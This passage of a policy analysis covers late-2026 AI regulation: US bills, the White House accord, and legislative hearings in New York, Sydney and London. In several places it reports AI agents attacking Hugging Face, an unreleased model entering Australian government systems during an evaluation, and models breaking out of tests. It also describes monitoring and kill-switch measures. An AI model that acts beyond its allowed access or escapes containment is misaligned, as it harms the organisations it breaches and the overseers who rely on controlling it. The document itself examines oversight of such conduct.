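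The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits and partly meets the demand for standards, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. It does not meet the third demand, and neither would a Senate bill like the one Stan described unless the senators gave up much of their preemption.

The disagreement over preemption is partly about trust in future officials. A company can reasonably complain that one state's audit rules might conflict with another's. But if the next Commerce Secretary enforced a federal duty of care weakly, a state could respond with its own law only if the federal standard were a floor rather than a ceiling. Advocates therefore have more to lose from preemption when the federal standard is vague than when the statute spells out what developers must do.

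Congress then broke for the midterm elections without passing a federal AI law.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, while the senators were negotiating, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too.

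Amodei wanted to slow down because he feared that in a year, or even six months, AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet", according to CNA. As a chief executive, he had an unusually good view of the technology, but outsiders cannot check his forecast from the evidence the companies have published. The July attack showed that large numbers of agents could work together on a break-in that nobody had asked for, though on a far smaller scale than he feared.

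An embedded evaluator could see things that a yearly auditor would miss. If Tarn started using a new model internally, the evaluator could ask that week what the model had access to. An auditor who arrived months later might find only a tidy record of the decision. Embedded evaluators would also be well placed to notice badly isolated tests like those that led to the summer's incidents.

A weakness of the arrangement is that the evaluator needs the company's permission to be there. Tarn could limit what she sees, restrict what she publishes or end the arrangement. She may also grow reluctant to criticise people she eats lunch with every day. Bank regulators have long placed examiners inside large banks and face a similar problem, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't remove them.

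In a letter written four days after Amodei's essay, the advocacy groups welcomed recent promises of transparency as a step forward but said the promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Amodei partly conceded the point in November by proposing to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for overseeing safety. Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

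The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that he presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

Trump argued that government should not slow the industry down. He vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Earlier in September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. CNA reported that he also dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

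A better argument for self-policing than the one about guardrails is that the accord applied at once, whereas the first audits under the FRONTIER Act would have been at least a year away. The accord also included Meta and xAI, whose wishes for federal law were much less clear than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. And companies sometimes restrain themselves even when it puts them at a real disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model.

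The terms are modeled on ordinary corporate governance, where a board committee hears from the auditor and can overrule the chief executive. That could help if Tarn's managers were hiding bad news from the directors, but it would help less if the directors knew and wanted to launch anyway, since their main duty is to the company and its shareholders.

| | Embedded evaluators | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
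|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Outsiders working inside the company | External auditor and a board committee | Auditor; licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| What happens if the company stops cooperating | Public criticism | Public and presidential criticism | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Who can stop a model | The company | The company | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

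Presidential criticism could matter more than the table suggests. After the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, companies might keep a "morally binding" promise to a president who could act against them. But this pressure depends on his opinion of each company, and the public can't predict when he will use it.

In 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal called the earlier White House commitments unspecific and unenforceable. He and Senator Josh Hawley proposed compulsory federal tests in 2025, and in September 2026 Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. The new accord is also unenforceable, and neither senator had reason to think its voluntary audits could replace the tests in their bill.

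### The SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) published an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and civil penalties. The bill would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger".

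Much of this overlaps with the FRONTIER Act. The important difference is that this proposal would let states go further. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that California could demand faster incident reports or Illinois stricter audits. Maloy also wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Her support shows that preemption divides Republicans from one another as well as from Democrats.

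Jacobs rejected the reasoning behind the White House accord. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said, pointing to models that had broken out of tests and attacked other companies. A rule that responds to those incidents has to cover testing and internal use, so its effect will depend heavily on the definitions in the final text. Beyer said the three were still consulting experts on the wording and working with the relevant committees.

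A strict reading of "serious and immediate danger" could prevent the government from acting on Tarn's model until an attack had begun. The FRONTIER Act's standard of "present or impending" risk gives officials more discretion than some companies will want.

### A new majority and an old president

By the time the outline appeared, Democrats had won the November elections. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure combines two subjects, and a voter angry about a local data centre's electricity use may have no view on who should audit frontier models.

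In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued on 1 December that voters had backed guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She will be in the majority in January, while Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, will be in the minority. That should give her more influence over preemption, on which many Democrats had thought the June draft conceded too much.

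The new Democratic majority still can't pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A bill with binding rules therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and sponsors may have to offer some preemption to get either.

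Democrats also had to decide who would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea because it would reduce their authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

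Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and thought it might join the other AI bills in a single package for a House vote in December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of the government in six more states. Any of those states could copy the Illinois audit law in 2027. Developers would then have more reason to want a single federal standard, and more state laws would be at risk if Congress passed one.

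## Companies questioned in New York, Sydney and London, October 2026

Between 5 and 13 October 2026, legislators in New York, Sydney and London questioned executives of the leading AI developers. The voluntary White House accord was only days old, and the legislators wanted to know whether the companies would also accept binding rules.

### New York: would you hold back a model that failed an outside test?

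The New York City Council heard from four companies on 5 October. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, listed the witnesses:

- Anthropic: Logan Graham, head of the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities.
- OpenAI: Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations.
- Google: Alice Friend, a global director of AI policy.
- Meta: Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation.

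The council also invited former employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI who had spoken out about the dangers of AI.

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the four company witnesses to promise under oath not to release a model that failed a test. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that she meant both the company's internal tests and evaluations by outsiders the company had not chosen. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own evaluators, which Menin's pledge would no longer have allowed.

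None of the reported answers was a plain yes. Dwyer said OpenAI wouldn't release models it didn't consider safe. She added that outside experts and the American and British governments took part in its evaluations, and that the company had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of Anthropic's process. Cahill described a safety system with several layers, and Friend said Google used frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities.

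Suppose Tarn has a new model that can attack water plants, and an evaluator Tarn did not choose tests it and finds that the model's safeguards fail too often. Under Menin's pledge, Tarn would have to hold the model back. Under a promise like Dwyer's, which depends on what the company itself considers safe, Tarn could decide that the evaluator had been too strict and launch anyway.

The companies had a fair reason to hesitate, since Menin's request as reported left out who would choose the evaluators and what would count as failing. An unqualified evaluator could set an absurd test and block a harmless model. A statute could solve this by licensing evaluators and defining the tests, which an executive can't do when answering a question at a hearing.

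Some of the discussion was about whether companies can measure the risk. Graham said Anthropic had spent four years trying to quantify risks, including those from biology and hacking, and had published its estimates of how likely certain threats were. He admitted the process was intricate. Friend thought the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Asked about the same subject, Cahill said he didn't want to be imprecise.

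Friend is probably right about the probabilities, but a company can agree to a test without knowing how likely an attack is. Tarn, for example, could promise to delay any model whose safeguards let through more than one dangerous request in a thousand. The uncertainty matters more to whoever has to decide whether one in a thousand is the right limit.

Dwyer also acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to keep AI safe, and said OpenAI supported specific rules for frontier models. Sam Altman had told the Senate the same about self-regulation in 2025, while opposing heavy-handed prior approval. A company can therefore agree with this general point and still oppose most ways of acting on it.

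Neither ABC Color nor CBS News reported what the four witnesses said about liability for harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opposed blanket immunity from such liability in June.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI, did not attend, although the council had subpoenaed it. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the company wrote that it wanted to work with the city but wouldn't be at the hearing, and the city began pursuing legal action. Six days earlier, the company had signed the White House accord. Unlike the accord, the subpoena gave the council a legal claim against a company that stayed away.

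The council was considering ten bills on AI. Menin said the city's legislation included a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down, and that she wanted the companies to explain how one would work. A city has limited power over a model trained in another state, and a federal law that displaced state rules on frontier models would probably displace city rules too.

### Sydney: how soon must a developer report a break-in?

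The next day's hearing was about an incident in June, when an unreleased OpenAI model got into several Australian government websites, including a private portal with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not reached any personal health records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives the main dates:

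- 18 June: the model accesses non-public Medicare statistics.
- August: OpenAI discovers this while reviewing its training incidents, after the news that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.
- 10 September: OpenAI notifies the Australian government by emailing a publicly listed address.
- Late September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breaches to the public.

Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon began by apologizing. A committee member asked why the company hadn't contacted ministers as soon as it knew. "In retrospect, we should have done what you're suggesting," he replied, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

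Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify the affected party even before it fully understood an incident. It had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach the previous week, within 48 hours. OpenAI was also monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

He said OpenAI would support a mandatory framework for disclosing incidents because it would set "clear expectations". He explained that the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions and should have asked more people how to do that well. This is one of the better arguments any company has made for a binding rule, because it comes from a case in which the voluntary approach had just failed.

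Kwon's answer may also go further than OpenAI's June blueprint for American law, which limited incident reports to deployed models. The model that entered the Medicare portal had not been deployed, but Kwon didn't say which incidents the Australian rule should cover.

Kwon, one of the witnesses, had signed OpenAI's 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Medicare breach might not have counted as a safety incident under the bill, because it did not obviously raise the risk of a catastrophe.

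American reporting rules would have been of little use to Australia. California's SB 53 does not cover a breach of this kind during an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act might cover it as a loss of control, but the developer would report it to officials in Washington. A government that wants to hear about attacks on its own systems needs a rule requiring the developer to tell the victim.

A deadline would have helped only partly in this case. Even if OpenAI had found the breach on the last day of August, a 72-hour limit from discovery would have run out on 3 September, a week before it sent the email. But most of the delay came before discovery, because OpenAI took at least six weeks to find the breach. A duty to report what a company knows gives it no reason to look harder, so Australia would also need to require developers to monitor their tests and keep records.

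Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that after the Hugging Face attack the company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said. No outsider appears to have repeated the search, so the committee had to rely on Anthropic's account.

The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and was considering whether the industry needed more regulation or oversight. It also wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia, which may make it reluctant to impose rules much stricter than those elsewhere.

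### London: two companies accept binding rules and two avoid the question

The British hearing on 13 October covered the widest range of rules. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had written to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI three weeks earlier. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists some of the questions the committee might ask, including whether safety testing before release should be required by law and whether companies accepted compulsory reporting of serious incidents. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, told the companies that recent warnings had shown British policy was "not yet fit for the future".

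Members first heard from four AI researchers, including former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler. The UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) names the company witnesses who followed: Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta.

Booth-Smith said that rules for AI companies should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments weren't enough, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Duff Gordon was more cautious. He thought some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that voluntary commitments were not a good long-term plan for the most advanced models. He also supported an international convention.

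Larter was asked directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, and replied that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. "Standards" could mean technical methods that companies adopt voluntarily or safety levels that a law enforces. His answer was vaguer than the personal plan that Demis Hassabis, his chief executive, had published in July, which suggests that the plan had not become the company's position in Britain.

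Sherman said that Britain already had regulators for each sector, so it was not starting from scratch. In February he had already told another parliamentary committee that the British strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

Sector regulators have useful powers over discrimination and the misuse of personal data. Several told Parliament in February that they lacked money more than legal authority, and that they would prefer better coordination to a single AI regulator. But Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that the communications, data protection and equality regulators cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. They could investigate a business that used Tarn's model badly, but they could not stop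 Tarn from launching it. This was also the main weakness of the sector-based approach that IBM and Google had favoured in 2023.

In September, before the hearing, OpenAI's Duff Gordon had backed stricter British rules for the few companies, including his own, that build the most powerful systems, and urged the government to use the political opportunity. Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to leave out start-ups with less powerful systems.

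Members also asked what would happen if British intelligence agencies or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate immediately and could stop training or deployment if it controlled the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency produced convincing evidence. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, both warned that other companies sometimes host their models and that a developer can't always switch those copies off.

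That partly answers Menin's question in New York about a kill switch. A law that required only developers to have one would not reach every copy of the model, so legislators would also need to place duties on the cloud companies that host it. Both measures together would still not be enough for a model that anyone can download.

Under the two promises, the company still makes the final decision. If AISI told Tarn that its model could disable water plants, Tarn could reply that the evidence wasn't convincing. Duff Gordon gave some evidence that OpenAI would act responsibly: it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that he said this showed OpenAI was "not racing to the bottom".

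Giving up a planned release is expensive, and a company that cared only about speed probably wouldn't have done it. But OpenAI itself chose the standard, ran the process and made the decision. A rival with a lower standard could have released a similar model, the problem binding rules would address.

### AISI tests models but cannot block them

The last panel was made up of government officials. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the committee that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one it considered dangerous. It doesn't certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, confirmed that the whole arrangement was voluntary for now.

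AISI can't insist on seeing a model either. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had criticised this in September. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that the institute has no statutory power and that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release. The committee wanted a single regulator and a broad AI bill.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without offering AISI a chance to test it first. De Zoete told Byrne in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* said AISI would reportedly also miss the chance to test new models that both companies launched on 22 September. Politico's sources said the White House had asked the companies to wait until American officials had finished their own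 tests. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, before its release.

Anthropic can support a legal duty in principle and still withhold a model from AISI when no such duty exists, particularly if its own government objects. But its conduct over Mythos 5.1 is a stronger argument for a statute than anything Booth-Smith told the committee, because it showed that a developer that had already said it wanted to cooperate with AISI could still withhold a model without breaking British law.

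A statutory right of access wouldn't remove the difficulty. If Washington told Tarn not to share its model and London required it to, Tarn might delay its British launch until the two governments agreed. The delay would only partly protect Britain from a model that nobody there had tested, because people abroad could still use it to attack British systems. British users would also wait longer for useful products.

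The hearing opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety, which the committee announced the next day. In UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He also said senior officials had admitted that the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

### The Commons report, "Guardrails for Growth"

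The committee published its conclusions in November as *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarised the report. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that small businesses in particular would adopt AI more readily if they trusted the safeguards, and thought Britain could export its expertise in testing AI.

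It asked the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and to appoint a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service if its risks cannot be controlled.

Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would advise them on the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would protect AISI's working relationship with developers, who might share less with an institute that could ban their products. But AISI and the regulator would have to compete for the same scarce experts.

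The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The table pairs each gap with what company witnesses had said at the three October hearings, as far as the press reported it.

| Gap in British safeguards | What company witnesses had accepted | How much further the committee went |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Google DeepMind would work on standards; OpenAI would release only what it considered safe | Much further: ministers would set the limits |
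| No statutory power to access models | Voluntary cooperation with AISI | Further: companies could no longer refuse |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Anthropic and OpenAI valued outside evaluation | Somewhat further: a regulator could compel it |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | OpenAI had added monitoring and could halt training of a model it controlled | Much further: a regulator could order a pause |
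| No compulsory, independently examined assessment before high-risk deployment | No plain promise to obey an outside test | Much further |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | OpenAI supported compulsory incident reporting | A little further: near misses too |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment | OpenAI and Anthropic would act on convincing warnings | Much further: the company would lose the final say |
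| Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that they don't control every copy | Further: no company offered a rule for this |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No reported commitment | Further: a clear liability regime |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No reported commitment | Further: legal protection and safe channels |

Booth-Smith said that rules should be mandatory and did not limit this to one subject, so Anthropic had accepted more in principle than the table can show. Its draft bill for the United States would also let the government seek a court order to block a model, though only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of very large harm, as Baker Botts noted. The British regulator could apparently act on weaker grounds, since the committee's test is whether the developer can adequately control the risk.

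Near misses matter more than that row of the table may suggest. If one of Tarn's agents tried to leave a test and an alarm stopped it, nobody would be hurt and Tarn might not count the attempt as an incident. A regulator that heard about twenty such attempts at different companies could warn the others before one succeeded. A duty to report near misses is hard to draft, because agents make many odd but harmless mistakes and a broad definition would overwhelm officials with reports.

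The proposed powers over release are close to the pre-release approval scheme Altman described to the US Senate in 2023. A high-risk system would need an externally reviewed assessment, and the regulator could prohibit its deployment. The bill would have to specify whether Tarn must wait for the regulator's answer or may launch if none comes, and it would have to define "high-risk". OpenAI wanted British law to cover only the most advanced laboratories, but a definition based on risk could also include a small company with a dangerous specialised model.

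The committee's power to pause training addresses the events of the summer more directly than a rule about release. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal during an evaluation, so a British regulator that could act only before deployment would have been too late. It is also the hardest of these powers to use, because officials would need to know what was happening inside a company, and most of the largest training runs take place outside Britain. Judging by its summary of its aims, the committee expected other countries to help. It asked ministers to publish objectives within three months for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, covering access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases.

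Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up part of this at the end of November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" and read from an AISI letter warning that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. AISI said it remained highly uncertain about this. Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, list his four aims for an international agreement:

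- AI systems do what people want, and users can tell when something has gone wrong.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is beneficial and that criminals can't easily get hold of it.

The second and third aims match two of the committee's recommendations, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported most of what those aims involve. None of the four aims gives a regulator the power to stop a model. The committee went furthest beyond the companies' positions in proposing that power.

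Burnham hopes that world leaders will adopt the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI will propose technical standards for the other countries to discuss before the summit. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Commons committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee report, so its formal answer on the bill is due in January 2027.
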